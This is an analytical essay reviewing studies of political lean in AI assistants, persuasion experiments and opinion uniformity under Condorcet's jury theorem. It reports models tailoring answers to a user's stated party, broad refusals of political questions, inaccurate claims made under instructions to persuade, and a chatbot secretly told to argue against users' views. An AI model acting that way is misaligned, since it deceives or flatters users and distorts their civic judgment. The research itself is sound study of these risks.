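The oldest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and the model has to choose how far it agrees with each. The answers produce an economic score and a social score, so researchers can compare the model with people, parties and other models.

Few users make an assistant pick its answer from a list. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an essay responding to an early paper that found such a bias, reports a test of GPT-4 on the paper's 62 statements. The model declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered 5 directly. When it had to pick from a list, it answered directly about 80 percent of the time. The paper's result also depended on the order of its questions. Its prompt asked how an average Democrat and an average Republican would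 answer, and when a critic reversed those two requests, the model's own answers mostly matched those it gave for the Republican.

This objection is weaker for verdicts, because a user who adds "just pick one" also forces a choice. Questionnaires may also be better at comparing models than at placing any one of them on the political spectrum. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a finding that the choice of model explains over 90 percent of the variation in scores, while question phrasing explains under 2 percent.

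A more realistic method is to ask a model for an ordinary piece of writing and have a judge, usually another model, label which side the writing takes. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. To check their judge, two of them labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. The best judge model almost never labelled a text that argued for an issue as arguing against it, though it often confused wholly one-sided texts with mostly one-sided ones.

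However, models that judge political content can lean politically themselves. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content.

Researchers can also have a model vote on real proposals and compare its votes with those of political parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) does this with parliamentary motions, leaving out their preambles because they often contain persuasive language. A specific bill has costs and details that a slogan about free markets lacks. But a yes/no vote is still a forced choice, and the model may have memorized how the real vote went.

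The remaining method is to show a model's answers to people of different parties and ask them which side each answer favours. Their ratings measure perceived slant, including the effects of tone and omission, which a questionnaire misses. They don't measure accuracy, because a true statement can sound partisan to people who dislike its implications.

### The early findings

Most early studies used questionnaires and found that models were left-libertarian, meaning left of centre on economics and permissive on social questions. One of the best known found this for ChatGPT in 2023. According to Barmettler, later studies found the same across dozens of models and several countries, although one found right-leaning answers on law and order.

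Free-text tests showed the same lean. Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in late 2024 and compared their texts on 20 issues with the opinions of American volunteers on a political website. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues.

Even in this period, the result could depend on the questionnaire. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in 2025. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier study, but the Pew Research Center's quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

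### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Barmettler tested whether a political lean on a questionnaire carries over to concrete decisions. Sixty-six models answered the 2023 questionnaire from Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Nine leading models then voted on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, they read only the summary from the official German-language booklet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98 percent of the time, which left eight models to analyse.

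On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most models agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte or the centre-right FDP. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. Agreement shifted away from the left for all eight models.

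Part of this shift may come from a tendency to reject change of any kind. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, so its votes don't show a preference for the right. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often than other parties, and a model that rejects nearly everything will often disagree with them. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so this tendency can't explain their shift.

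Models' agreement with centrist parties might be partly explained by their memory of referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters in 97.9 percent of the referendums. Barmettler argues that remembering the results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that reproduces nearly every result will agree most with whichever party is on the winning side most often, usually one in the centre. Barmettler also found that models didn't match the results significantly less often in votes held after their release. That finding rests mainly on two older models with eight later votes each, so it doesn't establish whether GPT-5.4 relied on memory.

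The study is therefore good evidence that a questionnaire score doesn't predict how a model will vote on real proposals, but weaker evidence that the models are centrist. Some models' answers also depended on the language of the booklet. Mistral gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on only half of the referendums, while GPT-5.4 did so on nearly all of them.

### Swedish writing tasks

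In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used the free-text method before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 issues from Swedish voting advice applications and added 10 of their own. They combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to social media captions, and wrote each prompt in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions. Six models produced about 148,000 texts, and a seventh labelled each one on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

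With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models' texts were closest to the positions of the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

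Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged about 0. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.5, while the others averaged +0.8. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026).

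The results don't justify such a reassuring title. No model argued against a neutrally worded proposal in most of its texts on any of the 107 issues. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which come from opposite sides of the same dispute. Some of the "neutral" prompts probably caused this, since one reads "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that argues for whatever proposal it receives will agree with every party some of the time, so it will seem centrist.

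Bruinsma and colleagues' distance measure also favours parties with mild positions. A balanced text scores 0, which is closer to a party that agrees with a proposal (+1) than to one that completely agrees (+2). A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. The comparison between Grok and the other models is more reliable, because all six received the same prompts.

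### What users of different parties see

Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans saw a stronger slant.

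Democrats saw the slant too, which makes it much less likely that Republicans saw it only because their own views were far from the answers. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, whose average rating was indistinguishable from neutral.

In one answer that people rated as left-leaning, a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and of higher quality, and trusted them more.

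In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He therefore objects to OpenAI and Anthropic using their own models as judges in the studies of political bias they published in 2025.

In the same essay, Hall reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models in late summer 2025. A year later, the Swedish study found it the most conservative of six models. xAI changed the model in between, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Washington Post's test used the same version as the Swedish study and found that Grok leaned left. A claim that Grok leans left or right therefore has to specify the issue, the language, the version and the method of measurement.

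### How a stated identity changes the answer

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models through the last four months of the campaign. They wrote 573 questions and 22 variations on how to ask them, and sent the resulting 12,606 prompts to the models almost daily. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

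Some variations added a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Every model that Cen and colleagues analysed changed its answers to some extent. Gemini models changed the most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. Answers about the candidates, campaign events and the importance of the election were the most sensitive. A model might only have added information relevant to the user, so these changes don't necessarily show slant. The models are also two years old.

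In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured the direction of the change in six newer models. They used the 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and counted how often each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers.

| What the user says | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
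|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

Telling the models that the questioner was a Republican moved every model across the political center, while telling them the questioner was a Democrat made much less difference. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models already expected a left-leaning questioner. When they gave no identity and asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the one Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. So a standard questionnaire may cause some of the lean it measures by leading models to assume that the questioner leans left.

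The wording of the prompts may exaggerate the effect. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would, and a model that did so would be following an instruction. The shift was also much smaller in the audit of ChatGPT's memory, which used real users' past conversations.

In *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, Kulp (2025) reports Cen's suggestion that assistants begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop from there. On a question about voting systems, this would mean giving every user the same account of how the systems work before asking what they want from an election. The ranking could then change with the user's stated aims but would not change with their party.

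### A lean or the weight of evidence

A model can also look partisan because it is accurate. If the evidence on a question supports what Democrats believe, a model that follows the evidence will score as left-leaning on it, and correcting the score would make the model less accurate. Röttger and colleagues mention research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left, but say they can't determine from their own results what causes the lean.

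Evidence is unlikely to explain all of the lean, because much of it appears on questions that facts don't settle. Democratic voters in the *IssueBench* comparison were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, yet all the models clearly opposed it. On 10 of the 20 issues, the models took more extreme positions than the voters of either party, usually in the progressive direction. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also chose questions on which people can accept the same facts and still disagree.

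The results on stated identity support the same conclusion. The evidence about a policy doesn't depend on who asks, so when a model reverses its answer for a user who says they are a Republican, at least one of the two answers must be based on something other than the evidence. The model's answer might still start from the evidence and then shift toward the user's presumed views.

Researchers disagree about what that other source is. Brookings points to training data, much of which comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. Barmettler thinks the more likely source is a later stage of training, in which developers use people's ratings to shape a model's answers. Models seem to start near the centre and move left at that stage. Chinese and Western models also ended up in nearly the same place on the Smartvote questionnaire, but Chinese developers train on a lot of Western text too, so the similarity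 doesn't rule out training data as the source.

On electoral systems, accuracy could explain why a model says that larger districts make parliaments more proportional, even if that helps one party, but not why it consistently gives proportionality more weight than single-party government.

### Whether training for balance removes a lean

Developers train models to decline political questions or to present several sides. It is disputed whether this removes a lean or only stops the model from expressing it openly.

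Refusals seem to hide a political lean more than they remove it. Most chatbots that Brookings tested had safeguards against taking sides, but answered after one or two reminders to choose an option. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing. Yet in the Swiss study, Gemini's refusal rate fell from 98 percent to 13 percent when Barmettler supplied the full German booklet instead of the summary. The referendums were the same, so its training had not made it refuse the same questions consistently.

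Balanced writing is harder to assess. GPT's texts in the Swedish study were much closer to neutral than the other models', but GPT was most and least favourable on largely the same issues as they were (average correlation 0.77). This suggests that balance training weakened GPT's positions more than it changed their pattern, although prompts that nudged every model in the same direction could also produce such a correlation. The re-test of The Washington Post's questions is more direct evidence, because GPT-5.5 usually gave both sides but most of its answers still somewhat favoured the left-leaning one.

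In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, process 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and searched its internal activity for a pattern that separated the parties. Tam found a single direction in the model's activation space that did this. When one tweet came from a Republican and another from a Democrat, their scores along this direction put them in the correct order about 94 percent of the time. Removing or amplifying the activity along this direction while the model was writing shifted the politics of its text.

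Tam concludes that partisan bias is part of how such models encode information and can't simply be patched. The experiment shows that the model represents the difference between the parties, not that it favours one. A model has to recognise partisan language to explain fairly why Republicans and Democrats disagree about ranked-choice voting, so deleting the direction might remove useful knowledge along with any lean.

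Models that refuse to answer may not always have a settled opinion either. Many models in the 2024 study refused to predict the election, so Cen and colleagues worked out predictions from their answers about exit polls. Suppose a model expects 20 percent of Harris's voters, 70 percent of Trump's and 50 percent of all voters to name the economy as their main concern. If Harris's share of the vote is $s$, then $0.2s + 0.7(1-s) = 0.5$, so the model's answers imply that she will get 40 percent. Answers to different exit-poll questions implied different winners, even for the same model.

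Balance training clearly changes what users read, and it may be enough protection when an assistant only surveys the options. But if the Irvine resident insists on a verdict, the assistant has to favour one option, and any remaining political lean can affect the choice.

### Lean on electoral reform

No published study appears to have directly measured whether models favor particular electoral systems. None of the 107 issues in the Swedish study concerns electoral rules. A benchmark from the company Vetto includes electoral systems among the topics of its 54 simulated debates, but it tests how a model behaves under sustained pressure from a partisan user, not which system the model prefers.

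The closest result comes from Barmettler's questionnaire, in which the models were significantly left of the Swiss parliament in 9 of 13 policy categories, but not in "democracy and media". This is slight evidence against a lean on institutional questions. The category covers more than electoral rules, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a lean. Switzerland also already elects its main chamber by proportional representation, so its parties argue about other reforms.

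In the United States, a technical argument can sound partisan because opinion on some reforms, including ranked-choice voting, tends to follow party. An assistant might tell the Irvine resident that ranked-choice voting prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote, and add that it eliminated the Condorcet winner, a Republican, in Alaska. Both statements are true, but a Republican may hear the first as a Democratic argument, and a Democrat may hear the second as a Republican one. A developer who relied only on perceived slant might train the assistant to leave both out.

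A recommendation made in technical language can still reflect a political lean. A model could favour ranked-choice voting because most of what it read about the system was favourable, and then find a theorem to support its choice. In the Opper sessions, Claude Opus 4.7's account of Alaska changed with its recommendation.

To tell whether a model recommends a voting rule for its properties or because of a political lean, a researcher could change which party benefits. The researcher would describe an invented city where a conservative party loses its seats because of vote-splitting, ask the model to recommend a voting rule, and then repeat the request with a progressive party in that position. The rules have the same properties in both cases, so a recommendation that changed with the party would reveal a lean.

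The test would also need to vary which option counts as the change. A model that rejects nearly every proposal, as Grok and Mistral did in the Swiss referendums, would have voted against adopting ranked-choice voting in Irvine and against repealing it in Alaska.

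## Whether their answers change people's opinions

A lean in an assistant's answers would matter little if the answers changed nobody's mind. Many experiments show that AI models can change political opinions. But most tested models that researchers had instructed to persuade, and the Irvine resident's assistant has no such instruction.

Three situations need separate evidence: a campaign instructs a model to win people over, a model leans to one side without being told to persuade anyone, and a user asks which option is best and gets a single verdict. The dispute over verdicts is mainly about the third situation, which has the least evidence.

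### Models with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models. In each conversation, the model had been told to argue for one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

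Hackenburg and colleagues report that talking with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a single 200-word message from it. For GPT-4.5, the shifts were about 10.5 points and 6.9 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Of eight strategies that researchers gave the models, supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across conditions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

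The researchers checked 466,769 claims made by the models and rated 81 percent of them accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

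The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of well-supported ones and continues with weaker ones. A long, confident answer about ranked-choice voting could include weak claims for the same reason, even if nobody intended to mislead.

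Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. This effect is small compared with the British ones, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved people's ratings of candidates by about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

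Models have improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The choice of assistant may matter too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models argued about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the Claude model tended to persuade people more than the others did.

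There is strong evidence, from several countries, hundreds of issues and tens of thousands of people, that a model can persuade when instructed to. But nearly all of these people were taking part in a survey that presented them with a political conversation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

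*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some participants. For the next eight weeks, it argued against those participants' opinions on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

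Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion changed support by an estimated 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

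The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never received the hidden message, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. People who did receive an argument changed their opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

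Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, double the overall figure but still well under half the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their reasoning is persuasive in the case of a company that wants to change opinions secretly, but less so in the case of the Irvine resident, who has already raised the topic and wants a full answer. Such conversations are rare, which limits how many people an assistant can influence, but a person who is having one can still be influenced.

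### Models that lean without instructions to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) is the most direct test of whether a model's political lean changes people's opinions when nobody has asked it to persuade them. Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, which all favoured Joe Biden. Biden's lead over Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 percentage points before the conversation to 4.6 after it, though some of the change could have come from spending a few minutes thinking about the election.

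In other experiments, researchers deliberately biased the assistant. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. People who wrote with it moved towards that side, both in their texts and in a survey afterwards.

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Compared with members of their own party who used the neutral version, Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative positions, and Republicans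 who used the liberal version became less favourable to those positions.

In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They submitted a plan, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
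|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The conservative and liberal chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one put more emphasis on security and the liberal one on fairness. A survey of voting systems that makes no recommendation could also be slanted by which considerations it stresses.

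However, the researchers had told these chatbots which way to lean, so they were probably more one-sided than most commercial assistants. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only right after the conversation. In a longer study, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

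Together, these results make it likely that a model with a clear lean influences the opinions of people who discuss a topic with it, even when its answers aren't meant to persuade them. They don't establish the effect of the milder leans that developers have tried to train out of current models.

### A single verdict on request

The Irvine resident asks an ordinary assistant which option is best, reads one answer and leaves. Several of these experiments come close to part of that situation, but none reproduces it.

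Short messages can persuade, so even a brief verdict could do harm. Besides the British experiments with 200-word messages, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes on several policies, including polarised ones such as an assault weapons ban. Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading its message, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. However, these studies tested messages written to persuade, whereas a careful verdict would also include the case against its conclusion.

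The laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues is closest in form to an assistant ranking proposals, because its AI adviser simply recommended a choice. People's answers changed, though only on private dilemmas.

The budget task in Fisher and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles asking an assistant to rank proposals, since 48 percent of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on how to divide the money. About 6 percent of the same people asked for its opinion when they were learning about obscure topics. People may therefore ask for an opinion more readily when they have to make a decision, as voters do. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the chatbot's opinion from that of everything else it wrote.

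Atkinson and Saproza studied verdicts that an AI gives when asked. They calculated how well Gemini's recommendations fitted German voters' views, but did not test whether voters would follow them.

A requested verdict could influence people more than an unrequested argument, because those who ask are undecided or at least curious, and have chosen to trust the adviser. It could also influence them less, because one sentence in favour of STAR voting contains far fewer facts than a nine-minute argument. The available experiments don't show which is true. A reasonable guess is that a verdict with reasons would move opinion on an unfamiliar question by a few points out of 100, and that most of this effect would fade within a month, though much of it could remain for a vote held a week later.

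### Whether electoral reform is an easy subject

Few people have firm views on voting rules, so their opinions may be easier to change. The best evidence comes from Massachusetts, where Lin and colleagues tested their method on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian Magazine reports average effects of roughly 10 to 14 points, several times the effect on the American presidential race. According to PsyPost, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure, and support among those already in favour dropped considerably when it argued against.

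PsyPost's explanation is that opinion on the measure was less divided by party, and it suggests that AI may be especially powerful in local elections and single-issue campaigns. This is plausible, but conversations in Canada and Poland moved opinions of candidates by about 10 points, even though national elections have plenty of party cues. The U.S. presidential race may have been unusually hard to influence because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump. The Massachusetts experiment was also smaller than the U.S. presidential one, and its chatbot had instructions to persuade.

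Direct evidence on whether people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar topics is mixed. Fisher and colleagues found the same results among participants who had known nothing about a topic beforehand as among everyone else. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation may have had a smaller effect on people with stronger initial opinions, but this depended on how the researchers ran the analysis. The effect of hidden persuasion didn't vary with the strength of people's opinions. People with weak opinions are probably easier to persuade, but these results don't suggest that someone unfamiliar with voting systems will accept whatever an assistant recommends.

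Party cues also vary between reforms. A Republican in Irvine may well know that Trump has attacked ranked-choice voting, and would weigh an assistant's recommendation against that. Hardly anyone has heard a party leader discuss STAR voting or the number of seats per district, so an assistant might be the only source a voter consults about them.

The number of people who ask for voting advice limits how much assistants can affect an election result. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ask at some point before an election is much higher, because people have many conversations.

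Suppose 3 percent of a city's voters ask an assistant about a ballot measure, all get the same verdict, and one in ten of them switches sides as a result. Then 0.3 percent of voters switch, and the margin moves by 0.6 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That would have been enough to reverse Alaska's 2024 result, but few measures are that close. If 60 percent of those who asked got one verdict and 40 percent got the opposite, the margin would move by only 0.12 points.

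Assistants could therefore have a large effect on the people who ask them but little effect on most elections. This would change if many more people asked, and could change if assistants got people to do more than vote, such as sign petitions for a new measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests that they can.

### When a change of opinion is a harm

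Changing someone's opinion isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a resident opposes ranked-choice voting because she thinks it gives some people two votes. An assistant explains that each ballot counts for one candidate at a time, and she decides to support the measure now that she understands the system better.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether AI could correct economic misconceptions. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who had received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which is a very large effect.

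A change of opinion is harmful when it depends on something the person would object to if she knew about it. The resident might support ranked-choice voting because an assistant told her that it eliminates spoilers, which is false. The assistant might have told her only true things, but described the system's successes and left out Begich's elimination in Alaska. She might have mistaken the assistant's preference for proportionality over one-party government for an expert finding, when it was a value judgment that she doesn't share. Or the company might have secretly instructed the model to favour the measure.

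In each case she has reason to feel misled, even if ranked-choice voting would be good for Irvine. A useful test is whether she would keep her new opinion after learning how the assistant produced its answer, as the person who learned that nobody gets two votes would.

The size of an effect on opinion can't show whether the effect is harmful. An accurate correction might move someone by 30 points and a concealed slant by only one. Researchers who want to measure harm need to record which claims changed people's minds and whether those claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues did part of this when they checked the models' accuracy. The same answer could also do harm that no individual notices if it pushed millions of people in one direction.

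### Telling users about a lean

One proposed safeguard is to tell people that the model leans politically. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this by showing some participants a warning before their conversation. One version said that AI models can be biased and that companies try to correct this, but didn't specify the direction of the bias. Another said that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources that sided with the opposing party. The strongest version added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

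The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent and the milder partisan one by 23 percent. Both reduced it significantly more than the message that didn't specify a direction of bias. A standard notice that "AI can make mistakes" or "may be biased" would therefore probably reduce persuasion less than one that states which way the model leans.

Most of the effect remained even after the strongest warning. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more, which is what a defender of verdicts would want. But warnings also made people more resistant to the model in general, including when it was right. Among participants who had strongly held a misconception, 34 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest one.

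Noticing a chatbot's bias doesn't seem to protect users from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of the people with a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as the others. This is weaker evidence than the test of warnings, because the groups were small and people judged the bias after the conversation. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were influenced less on the conservative topics. This suggests that general knowledge of AI may help, although such people probably differ in other ways too.

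In practice, it is hard to write a true warning about an assistant's bias on electoral systems. "This assistant leans left" might lead a Republican to discount an accurate account of monotonicity and a Democrat to trust an inaccurate one. A more useful notice would state how often the assistant recommends each system when asked the same question many times, but a developer or outside auditor would have to measure that first.

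### Giving reasons on both sides first

Another proposal is for an assistant to set out the case for each option before giving its verdict, so that users can form their own opinion and compare it with the assistant's. The experiments give some reason to expect this to help, though they don't test it directly. If facts account for most of the persuasion, then facts on both sides should partly offset each other. The social media experiment supports this, because people who read the balanced account ended up less favourable than those who read the one-sided account.

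A balanced account can still change opinions. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on two topics, multifamily housing and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act, and the liberal chatbot didn't move them any further. The facts about these topics may have been enough to persuade people, or the neutral chatbot may have had a bias that the researchers didn't intend. An assistant that explains electoral systems fairly might likewise increase support for one of them without saying which is best.

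The verdict may also influence users more than the balanced survey before it. People in the laptop experiment followed a recommendation without reasons about as readily as one with good reasons, so a user might skim the survey and remember only the verdict. Someone in a hurry could ask for the verdict alone, and the survey would then fail to safeguard the people who rely on the verdict most.

Researchers could test whether an assistant's verdict changes people's opinions by recruiting people who are about to vote on an electoral reform. They would randomly assign each person to read a balanced overview, the same overview followed by a verdict, or a verdict alone. The verdict would favour either the reform or the existing system, also at random. The difference in opinion between people given opposite verdicts would measure the influence of the verdict itself. Researchers could also ask a few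 questions about how each system works, to check whether those who read the overview first had understood what they were choosing.

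## Whether one adviser for millions makes civic opinion more uniform

An assistant could damage public decisions even if every answer it gave were reasonable. On questions with a right answer, it could cause correlated error, in which many people make the same mistake and their mistakes no longer cancel out when they vote. On any question, it could also narrow public debate, because people who have all read much the same answer may consider fewer proposals and weigh fewer values.

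### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about how often majorities are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

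If 1,001 independent voters are each right with probability 0.55, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs 501, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other in the polling booth, but it doesn't ensure that they meet Condorcet's independence condition. Two strangers who read the same misleading article will tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such shared influences common causes and says they exist "in abundance".

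### When voters copy an assistant

In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong added to Condorcet's model an opinion leader whom each voter copies with some probability. An assistant that gives everyone the same verdict could act as such a leader. Suppose a share $c$ of the voters copies the assistant and the rest judge for themselves, each with a 0.55 chance of being right. When the assistant is wrong, only the independent voters can be right, so the expected share of correct votes is $0.55(1-c)$. This falls below one half once $c$ exceeds 1/11, which is 91 of the 1,001 voters.

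The table shows how often the majority is right. The last column assumes that the assistant is right 90 percent of the time.

| Voters who copy | Majority right when the assistant is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 91 | 50% | 95% |
| 150 | 1% | 90% |

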